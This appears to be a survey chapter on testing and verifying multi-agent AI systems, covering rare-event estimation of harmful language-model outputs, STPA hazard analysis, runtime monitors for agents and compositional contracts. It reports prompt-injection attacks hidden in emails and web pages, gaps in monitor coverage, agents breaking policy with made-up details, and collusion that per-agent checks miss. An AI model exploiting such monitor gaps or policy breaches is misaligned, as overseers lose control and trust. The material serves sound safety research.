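In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models. One model with 8 billion parameters answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most probable response, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. They then changed the model's internal numerical values to make harmful answers more likely, and corrected their estimates for the change. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

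Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities down to 10^−9. For one family of events with probabilities below 10^−7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. With the smaller one, typically 5% of estimates for such events were wrong by a factor of about 16 or more.

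Importance sampling works only if the altered system produces every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose a shared signal also causes a breach on 1 day in 10,000, but the altered system produces that signal only once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include the signal, so the estimate will be 1.25 breaches in 10,000 days when the true figure is about 2.25. Testers can't detect the error from the sample, because the breaches in it look consistent.

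The correction also becomes unstable in long runs. It multiplies the ratios for all the tokens together, so a ratio of just 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a factor of about 21,000. Three agents writing to one another all day produce many more tokens. Both teams also estimate the risk for one fixed input at a time, but Angell and colleagues found that harmlessly rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

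Importance splitting does not change the agents. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) lists it and importance sampling as the two main remedies for rare events. If the purchasing agents act one after another, the tester saves the simulation each time the first agent has spent 400 and restarts it many times from there, then does the same once the second agent has spent 400. A few hundred runs can measure each step's probability of 1 in 20, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 8,000.

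*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with text. It uses the model's internal values to identify unfinished responses that seem likely to end badly, and spends more samples on those. Splitting works only if the tester can recognise such intermediate steps, so it doesn't help when a sale sets off all three agents at once.

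#### Adaptive stress testing

A tester can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that leads to failure. Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A variant searches for cases in which a new system fails but an older one doesn't.

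For the purchasing agents, such a search would favour a sale that happens on 2% of days over a coincidence of three separate decisions that happens on 1 day in 8,000. Reid and colleagues also prefer deliberate disturbances to repeating normal days when looking for rare failures. But the method needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, and it can't find a failure that depends on an event missing from the simulator. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

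#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with a given unwanted behaviour. They plot −log(−log p) for the ten riskiest queries against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

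Suppose that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. For queries ten times as rare, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold step, it reaches about 2.7 for 1 query in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although every test query did so only rarely, if at all.

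Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

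The forecast assumes that the test includes enough risky queries for the straight line to have begun, and that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The second assumption fails if an attacker learns from failed attempts or the market changes. For example, a forecast for the purchasing agents based on ordinary trading days would not reliably predict their behaviour in the first week of a shortage.

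## Analysing hazards across the whole system

Testing the assembled purchasing system reveals only the failures that happen during the test. Analysts can also study the whole system on paper. They start from a harm, such as the firm overspending, and ask who or what is supposed to prevent it and whether that person or program has the information and authority to do so. The analysis covers both the software and the people who set limits and read reports.

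### Safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification. Safety is a property of the whole system, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The program that enforces a purchasing agent's cap of 400 works reliably even on a day when the firm spends 1,200. A broken program that blocked every order would be unreliable, but it would keep its agent from adding to the overspend.

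One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was meant to slow its descent with engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs, about 1,500 metres up, could make the sensors give a brief false signal. Engineers knew this, but nobody added a requirement that the software ignore such signals. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only identify the most probable cause, which was that the software stored the false signal and switched the engines off in response to it about 40 metres above the surface. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

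On this account, the legs moved as designed and the software met its written requirements. A test of the assembled lander might have exposed the fault, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly and didn't repeat the relevant part of the test after correcting the wiring.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents like this as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is a person's belief or a program's record of the process's current state. If the process model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though nothing has broken. The lander's software had recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air.

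### The four steps

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this model into a procedure. Leveson and John Thomas describe it in a handbook published in 2018.

The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). For the purchasing agents, one loss is that the firm can't pay its bills. Its hazard is that the firm spends more than 1,000 in a day, which leads to the loss if, say, a large customer also pays late. A second loss is that work stops for lack of supplies, and its hazard is that the agents can't buy needed stock although money remains. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, so the first is that total spending must not exceed 1,000 a day.

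The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. Suppose that a finance manager supervises the three agents:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets the caps; suspends purchasing | A statement at the end of each month |
| Each purchasing agent | Submits orders | Stock levels, prices and the fate of its own orders |
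| Each spending program | Releases or holds one agent's orders | That agent's total for the day |

No controller receives the day's total for all three agents. The spending programs can stop an order in time, but each receives only one agent's total. The manager can stop all three agents, but learns what they spent up to a month later. The analyst has found this missing feedback before anyone has run a test and without knowing how the agents choose their orders.

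In the third step, the analyst goes through each control action and asks whether it could cause a hazard by being missing, wrongly given, mistimed or wrongly prolonged. These are called unsafe control actions:

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The manager doesn't suspend purchasing when the total is about to pass 1,000 | Overspending |
| Wrongly given | A program releases an order that is within its agent's cap but takes the firm above 1,000 | Overspending |
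| Mistimed | The manager suspends purchasing after the total has passed 1,000 | Overspending |
| Wrongly prolonged | A suspension meant for one day continues into the next | Shortage |

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Suppose two agents have spent 400 each and the third has spent 150. When the third agent orders goods for 100, its program calculates a new total of 250, which is below 400, and releases the order. The firm's spending rises from 950 to 1,050. The program has worked correctly, but its process model leaves out the other two agents. In another scenario, the manager receives an alert in time, but the firm's rules require a second signature before anyone can suspend purchasing, so better feedback alone would not fix the problem.

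After changing the design, the analyst repeats the analysis. Suppose the firm gives the three programs a shared running total and lets each release an order only if the new total is at most 1,000. When the total is 900, two agents submit orders for 100 at the same moment. The programs checking these orders both read 900 and release them, so the firm spends 1,100. The question about timing should lead the analyst to this fault. The firm can remove it by using a single program that handles one order at a time and adds each order's price to the total before releasing the order.

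An auditor could have found the original fault faster by adding up the caps, but that would not have revealed the timing fault or the wait for a second signature. The four steps also lead the analyst to cases where nothing fails, which a fault tree can leave out.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

For a direct comparison with the part-by-part method FMEA, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a system that generates images from text. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who develop or evaluate such systems, then analysed three stages:

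| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 items, and the two sets overlapped. Both revealed, for instance, that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. The team that sets ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use, and the product team received no feedback from the filter that checks finished images.

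The same lead author carried out both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. Nobody checked how many of the predicted problems occur. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes less time than older methods and finds more causal scenarios. The image study doesn't settle this, because it counted unsafe actions and not the scenarios behind them. It does suggest that the benefit of STPA lies more in the kind of problem it finds than in the number.

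In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) also used two methods on one system, a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. They used SHARD to check how each flow of information could be absent, unwanted, early, late or wrong, and STPA to analyse the actions of the people involved. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from someone misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken components. The team therefore added requirements that make safety depend less on people acting at exactly the right moment. Because the two methods examined different aspects of the robot, the study can't show which is better.

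Researchers have begun to apply STPA to language-model agents as well. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that can list events, change them and send emails to resolve calendar conflicts. Each tool is harmless by itself, but the agent could move a meeting because of a medical appointment and then mention the appointment in an email to colleagues. The analysis produced two requirements: emails must leave out private details, and all attendees must hear about a change. Doshi and colleagues then turned these into rules that software can check.

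Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, compared three methods on a coding agent used inside a generic AI company:

- STECA, which looks for gaps in a system's early plans, showed that published safety policies describe some actions without naming anyone responsible for them.
- STPA showed that a command to stop the agent could come too late, even if the person giving it had correctly seen the need.
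- FRAM, which looks for harmful combinations of ordinary variation, showed that many small and individually reasonable changes could gradually weaken several safeguards at once.

The analyses used public documents, so a company would have to check the possible problems they identified against its own practice. The findings complement one another. For example, STECA identifies a missing responsibility, and FRAM helps explain what may happen over months if nobody takes it on.

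Mylius used STPA to examine a published safety argument for an AI research agent and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that were not explicit in it. But the argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin system and text-to-image tools. The main steps worked for all three but needed adapting to features such as opaque models and complex outputs.

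A tool that helps with hazard analysis can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of one such tool, which uses a language model. The analysis identified cases such as an unlogged model call and a report issued with unresolved errors.

### The argument from complex systems

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew on Leveson's work to argue that trained networks, and the organisations that build them, are complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce collective behaviour. Such systems are too interconnected to understand by studying their parts separately, and too organised for many statistical methods, which assume that events are independent. Studying the parts in pairs isn't enough either, as the example of three checkers with pairwise independent errors showed. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommended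 looking beyond a single root cause to conditions that make many accidents more likely, such as pressure to deliver quickly or a weak safety culture.

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put more weight on adaptation. For example, a city might build a highway to reduce congestion, but the extra space attracts more drivers and the roads fill up again. Steinhardt argued that the usual engineering remedies of reliability, modularity and redundancy either don't deal with such feedback or are impractical in trained networks. Redundancy can even make a network harder to study, as self-repair does. His suggestions included avoiding runaway feedback loops, deploying more varied models and not building some systems at all.

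Critics reply that an analyst can break a nonlinear system into parts without simply adding up their separate effects. Epidemiologists, for example, model how each infection leads to others and apply the same equations repeatedly. The same approach can work for agents. Suppose each message in an open group leads to m further messages on average. If m is below 1, a single message eventually produces a total of:

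1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The expected total is 10 messages when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. If m reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. This behaviour is strongly nonlinear, but we can predict it by measuring m and multiplying repeatedly. The prediction is only statistical, but no model of a real system can give absolute certainty.

This objection refutes the general claim that statistics and the study of parts can't handle complex systems. But the analyst still has to measure m while the agents are interacting, because no test of a single agent reveals it. Its value may also change as the agents adapt. Steinhardt notes that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less careful as case numbers fell, which kept the rate of spread roughly constant and made many policies less effective. Modellers can include a response like this only if they know it exists.

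Critics also point out that people can learn from repeated attempts to control a system. That helps a firm that can correct its limits after one bad day, but not if the first failure is catastrophic. The complex-systems argument is therefore a good reason to search for feedback loops before deployment. It doesn't include a procedure for finding them, but STPA provides one for loops that run through known controllers.

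### Limits of the method

#### No probabilities

STPA lists ways a system could cause harm but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The firm can't use it to predict how often the purchasing agents will overspend. Carlucci and colleagues reply that, for the risks they studied, there are no past catastrophes to count and no agreed way to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps with known probabilities. Numerical estimates would therefore look more precise than the evidence allows.

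That is a fair reason not to invent numbers, but the firm still has to decide which problem to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues leave that decision to developers, who have records of incidents and workloads. In the purchasing example, the firm could use STPA to choose scenarios and then use simulation to measure how often they occur.

#### Dependence on the analyst

Analysts may draw the system's boundaries differently and so find different hazards. An analyst who leaves suppliers out of the purchasing diagram may never ask what happens if one of them changes a price after the order. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this variation, but say that the methods let others inspect such judgements. A reviewer can see from the diagram that the suppliers are missing, which is harder to notice in an informal discussion.

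But being able to review an analysis doesn't show how much it has missed. Researchers could estimate that by giving several analysts the same system with known design faults and counting how many of the faults each analyst finds.

The work also takes time and skill. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and that developers often lacked the expertise to use it. In response, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although Thomas, an author of the Google report, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

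#### A control structure that changes

STPA assumes that someone can draw the control structure, but in an open group, agents may change it during a single run. The number of possible handovers also grows quickly with the size of the group. Three agents that can all delegate to one another have 6, counting each direction separately, and thirty have 870. If each handover has four kinds of unsafe control action, and each of those has four types of loss scenario, the larger group would require 13,920 checks.

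The firm can draw every connection that the software permits, whether or not the agents use it, and analyse similar connections together. One analysis of a handover may be enough for thirty identical agents, although it could miss problems that depend on a longer chain. The firm can also make the software block any connection that isn't in the diagram, and repeat the analysis before allowing new ones. This keeps the diagram accurate but makes the system somewhat less flexible.

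A better way to enforce a spending limit is to require every order to pass through the single program that tracks the firm's total. The agents can then reorganise themselves without breaking the limit, and the analyst has to draw only the part of the structure that stays fixed. This works because every purchase goes through one point and the limit applies to a number that a program can calculate. A general-purpose assistant can cause harm in many ways that don't all pass through one point.

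## Checking agents' actions against formal rules

A fixed workflow graph can be checked in advance, but agents in an open group decide what to do as they go, and nobody can prove that a plan is safe before an agent has produced it. However, an agent affects the outside world only through actions such as placing an order or sending an email, so ordinary software can hold back each action until it passes a check. Engineers call this runtime verification, and the program that does the checking is a runtime monitor.

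The program that tracks the firm's total spending is a simple monitor. It works regardless of which model runs the agents or why they place an order. Many rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a payment may be acceptable only after an approval. To enforce such a rule, a monitor needs a precise statement of which sequences of actions are acceptable.

### From a rule to a verdict

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about traces, the ordered records of actions in a run. G p means that p is true at every step, and F p means that p is true now or at some later step. The formula p U q ("until") means that q happens at some point and p is true at every step before then. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the rule "no payment before approval" becomes:

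(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

A run obeys the rule if no payment happens until there is an approval, or if no payment ever happens. The second condition is needed to cover runs with no approvals or payments.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a formula of this kind to stop an agent from issuing a refund before it has checked the refund policy. Each such formula corresponds to an automaton. The one for payments needs three states, and it starts in "Waiting":

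| Current state | After a draft order | After an approval | After a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

After a draft order, the verdict is undecided until the next action. An approval would permanently satisfy the rule, and a payment would permanently violate it. To prevent a violation, the monitor computes the next state before the payment goes through. If that state is "Violated", the monitor blocks the payment and leaves the automaton in "Waiting", so the agent can still ask for approval.

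Blocking works only for trace-safety properties, which are requirements whose violation can be detected at some finite point in a single trace. "Every payment must eventually have a receipt" is not one of them, because a missing receipt could always arrive later, so the verdict stays undecided until the run ends. Xiao and colleagues' monitor then reminds the agent of anything it still has to do, and records a violation if the agent doesn't do it. Another solution is to set a deadline, such as requiring the receipt within five actions of the payment. The automaton can then count down from five, and the rule is violated if the count runs out before the receipt arrives.

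### One monitor for each agent, or one for all

Checking a rule about money requires a running total, which could take too many values for the automaton to have a state for each. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep totals in separate counters and give the automaton only the result of a comparison, such as whether the total plus the new price is at most 1,000.

Suppose each purchasing agent has its own monitor for its cap of 400, and a shared monitor enforces the firm's limit of 1,000. The agents, A, B and C, then place these orders:

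| Order | Agent's total | Agent's own monitor | Firm's total | Shared monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders goods for 400 | 400 | Allows | 400 | Allows |
| B orders goods for 400 | 400 | Allows | 800 | Allows |
| C orders goods for 250 | 250 | Allows | 1,050 | Blocks |

As in the hazard analysis, each agent's own monitor works correctly but doesn't receive the firm's total. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that checking each agent separately misses patterns such as collusion and cascading failures. Xiao and colleagues treat other agents as part of an agent's surroundings in their monitor, and leave contracts between agents to future work.

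### How monitors perform in tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for writing rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider.

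One test gave 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, but the 58 programs in two of the categories turned out not to contain the relevant fault. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or about 91%. People inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action, while the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

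The checks are fast enough. But the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results don't show how many unforeseen risks such rules would cover.

Xiao and colleagues compared a formal monitor with other safeguards on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

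| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
| Formal monitor | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while the monitor still blocked 98%. This strongly supports keeping the check separate from the model, though the agent completed fewer permitted tasks. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form, which makes them unusually easy to turn into rules. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which develops the software their system is based on.

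The same rules did less well on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, detecting 75.1% of the violations. Correcting the monitor's reading of the most important fact, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining quarter went undetected because no rule covered them.

Agents can also cause harm without taking any action that a monitor can check. In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent read. For GPT-4o, rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and added 0.16 milliseconds per action. Across all 22 models in the test, 82% of the attacks that the rules missed involved no malicious action. Some only changed what the agent told its user.

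### Warning before a violation

Blocking actions such as payments can't prevent violations caused by time passing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the time is nearly up, the robot may be too far away to return before the limit. Their monitor therefore estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes early.

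It describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it then counts how often each combination of facts follows each other one. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is away, the next step is a return to the kitchen 50% of the time, a violation 20% of the time and no change 30% of the time. If a return ends the danger, the probability p of an eventual violation satisfies:

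p = 0.2 + 0.3p

This gives p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so the chance of staying safe is about 0.71. If the threshold is 0.9, the monitor intervenes.

The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response when the chance of staying safe falls below 0.9 | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
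| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent kept 80.4% of its original completion rate, finishing just under half of all tasks. Unlike a block, a warning doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent can ignore it.

The estimates assume that what happens next depends only on the chosen facts. If the robot stays away longer whenever a visitor arrives, and no fact records the visitor, the estimate will be wrong. The estimates also come from only 30 recorded runs per task, but the weaker of the two formal guarantees the researchers discuss requires at least 185. In tests with a simulated self-driving car, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe run.

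### Writing the right rule

Once the automaton for the approval rule reaches "Approved", it stays there, so a single approval permits any number of payments. If the firm wants a separate approval for each payment, a payment made in "Approved" must return the automaton to "Waiting". A monitor will enforce either version perfectly, so a report of no violations doesn't show that the firm has the rule it wanted.

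Language models can translate ordinary sentences into formal notation, but the translation often means something different from the original. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a task that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right task, so about 70% described a task that was solvable but wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model with extra training reached 34.2% correct.

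Zuo and colleagues check whether two descriptions mean the same thing by turning each into a graph of objects and relations, adding every fact that must be true once the goal is reached, and looking for a one-to-one match. This test is much stricter than checking whether a plan exists. But they covered only three simple kinds of planning task, and newer models may do better. Describing a task also differs from writing a safety rule, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often a model would mistranslate a spending policy.

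In *AgentSpec*, Wang and colleagues found similar errors when they asked OpenAI's o1 model to write safety rules for agents. Its rule to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Its rule to protect important files covered little beyond the files named in the examples. Its rule for a self-driving car in fog or rain limited the speed only in the fast lane.

Several checks can find such errors before a rule comes into use. Xiao and colleagues restrict the model to a fixed list of basic facts and translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. Their software also looks for rules that contradict one another, but a wrong rule may be consistent with the rest. The firm could also run each automaton on short traces for which it knows the right verdict. For example, the trace "approve, pay, pay" would reveal the flaw in the approval rule.

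### Whether blocked agents finish their work

Even when the rules are right, blocking an action doesn't complete the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings and retail orders under written policies. They used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and 2,970 runs in all. In one setup, a verifier checked each proposed action against the policy and sent rejected actions back for revision. With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, it stopped 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation:

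| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as rare without the verifier as with it, so the table doesn't show that the verifier made it rare. With the verifier, agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a compliant alternative and repeated itself or stalled. In other runs, the agent reached the right result but still broke the policy along the way, often using details it had made up.

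A verifier with a high interception rate can still allow many unsafe runs, because one missed violation makes a run unsafe. If the verifier has a 94% chance of stopping each violation, independently of the others, and an agent attempts ten, at least one gets through 46% of the time (1 − 0.94^10). An agent that repeats a rejected action also raises the interception rate without getting closer to a safe result.

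The verifier in this study was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, rather than a formal monitor. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, so it explains little of the result. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier with a program that rejects any customer or order number that did not appear in an earlier tool result. A formal monitor could enforce this rule exactly, but they have not tested this change.

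Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has replicated the study. They rate the certainty of its main finding "Very Low", the lowest grade on a scale for judging evidence, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

In other results, enforcement reduced task completion only slightly or even improved it. The formal monitor on SOPBench barely reduced the number of permitted tasks completed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple programmed checks before each action improved both safety and task success on a policy benchmark, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers a model towards a compliant action while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to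 70.6%. The effect of enforcement on task success therefore seems to depend on the agent and on how the system helps it to continue after a violation. For example, Xiao and colleagues' monitor sends the agent a message that identifies the broken rule and, where possible, what to do instead.

Such help is useless if no compliant action remains. Suppose the purchasing agents have spent 950 when a machine breaks down and needs a part that costs 100. The shared monitor correctly blocks the order, and the firm must wait until the next day for the part. To avoid this, the agents would have had to reserve some money earlier, while all their orders were still within the rules. According to Dantas and colleagues, current runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

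## When guarantees about parts hold for the whole

Three purchasing agents, each capped at 400, can together exceed a combined limit of 1,000, however carefully the firm tests or monitors each cap. Whether guarantees about the parts imply one about the whole is a question of logic, which engineers can sometimes settle on paper. The answer depends partly on the kind of property they want to guarantee.

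### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The simplest rule for combining contracts has two premises:

- Component M guarantees G, provided that A holds.
- Component N guarantees A, whatever happens around it.

If component M guarantees property G provided that a condition holds, and component N guarantees that condition, then M and N running together guarantee G. For example, a ledger program guarantees a correct total provided that no agent can edit its file, and the operating system guarantees that no agent can edit it.

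The reasoning is less obvious when two components rely on each other. For example, suppose two programs control the whole numbers x and y, which both start even. At each step, one program adds y to x and the other adds x to y. The first keeps x even while y is even, and the second keeps y even while x is even. Treating these guarantees as "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" is not enough to prove that both numbers stay even, because P and Q could both be false.

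Induction over time removes the difficulty. The first program's contract is that if y has been even up to step n, then x is even up to step n + 1. The second program's contract is the same with x and y exchanged. Both numbers are even at step 0, so both are even at step 1, and likewise at every later step. The extra step matters because if each contract required one number to be even only at steps when the other was even, both could turn odd at the same step without breaking either contract.

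The same circular reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen, as Abadi and Lamport pointed out in 1995. Suppose two agents must each place half of a joint order, and each guarantees to do so eventually if the other eventually does. Both can wait for ever without breaking their contracts. Induction doesn't help, because there is no first moment at which waiting becomes a breach. A deadline solves the problem if each agent must order by noon unless the other has already broken its contract. Neither can break its contract before noon, so both must order by then. A guarantee to order by noon if the other does would still let both wait.

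A small violation can also void a circular contract. If each of three purchasing agents guarantees to keep to its share of the budget only while the others keep to theirs, one agent that overspends by 1 releases the other two from their guarantees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This suits quantities such as speed or money, but according to the paper, nobody has a suitable measure of distance between the meanings of two plans. Where possible, it is safer to have a program enforce each agent's share regardless of what the others do.

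### Two repairs for the purchasing system

The firm can give its agents shares of 400, 300 and 300. If each agent keeps to its share, their total spending is at most 1,000, whatever they buy and whatever messages they exchange. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses the same argument for two payment providers under one budget. The charges at each provider stay within a recorded bound, and the two bounds add up to no more than the budget.

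This repair assumes that the agents have no other way to pay, that suppliers charge no more than the recorded prices, and that nobody adds a fourth agent without reducing the other shares. To move money between agents during the day, the firm must lower one share before it raises another. The repair can also leave money unused. If an agent with a share of 300 needs a part that costs 350, its program blocks the order even when the other two agents have spent nothing.

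A shared ledger, the repair from the hazard analysis, avoids this. It is a single program that checks every order against the firm's total. Any agent can use any money that is left, and the firm can add agents without changing the rule. But the ledger must never show less than the firm owes, and a supplier may charge the firm before the firm receives confirmation of an order. In the payment module that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the program therefore records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if the request times out. Purchasing also has to stop if the ledger stops working.

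The ledger also allows one agent to spend the whole 1,000 in the morning. The firm could combine the two methods by reserving 200 for each agent and putting the other 400 in a common pool. The total is still at most 1,000, and no agent can take another's reserve.

### Properties that can be lost in combination

Unlike confidentiality, staying within a spending limit is a trace-safety property, because a single day's log can show a breach. Noninterference, one form of confidentiality, requires that a system's secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider observes. For systems that make random choices, generalized noninterference requires every possible secret to be compatible with every public output the system can produce, so that the outsider can't rule out any secret. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference and still leak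 a secret when connected.

A small example shows how. Agent A knows a secret bit s, which is 1 if the firm would accept a higher price and 0 if not. Agent A picks a random bit r, agent B picks a random bit t, and they exchange these bits in private. Each then publishes one bit, where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise:

A publishes s ⊕ r ⊕ t

B publishes r ⊕ t

Whatever s and t are, A's random choice of r makes either published value possible, so A by itself reveals nothing. B's choice of t hides r in the same way. But anyone who sees both published bits learns the secret, because the bits match when s is 0 and differ when s is 1. Testing each agent alone would therefore miss a leak that occurs every time the pair runs.

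A tester can't prove this from a single log and has to compare runs with different secrets. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) named such requirements hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so it constrains the system's whole set of possible traces.

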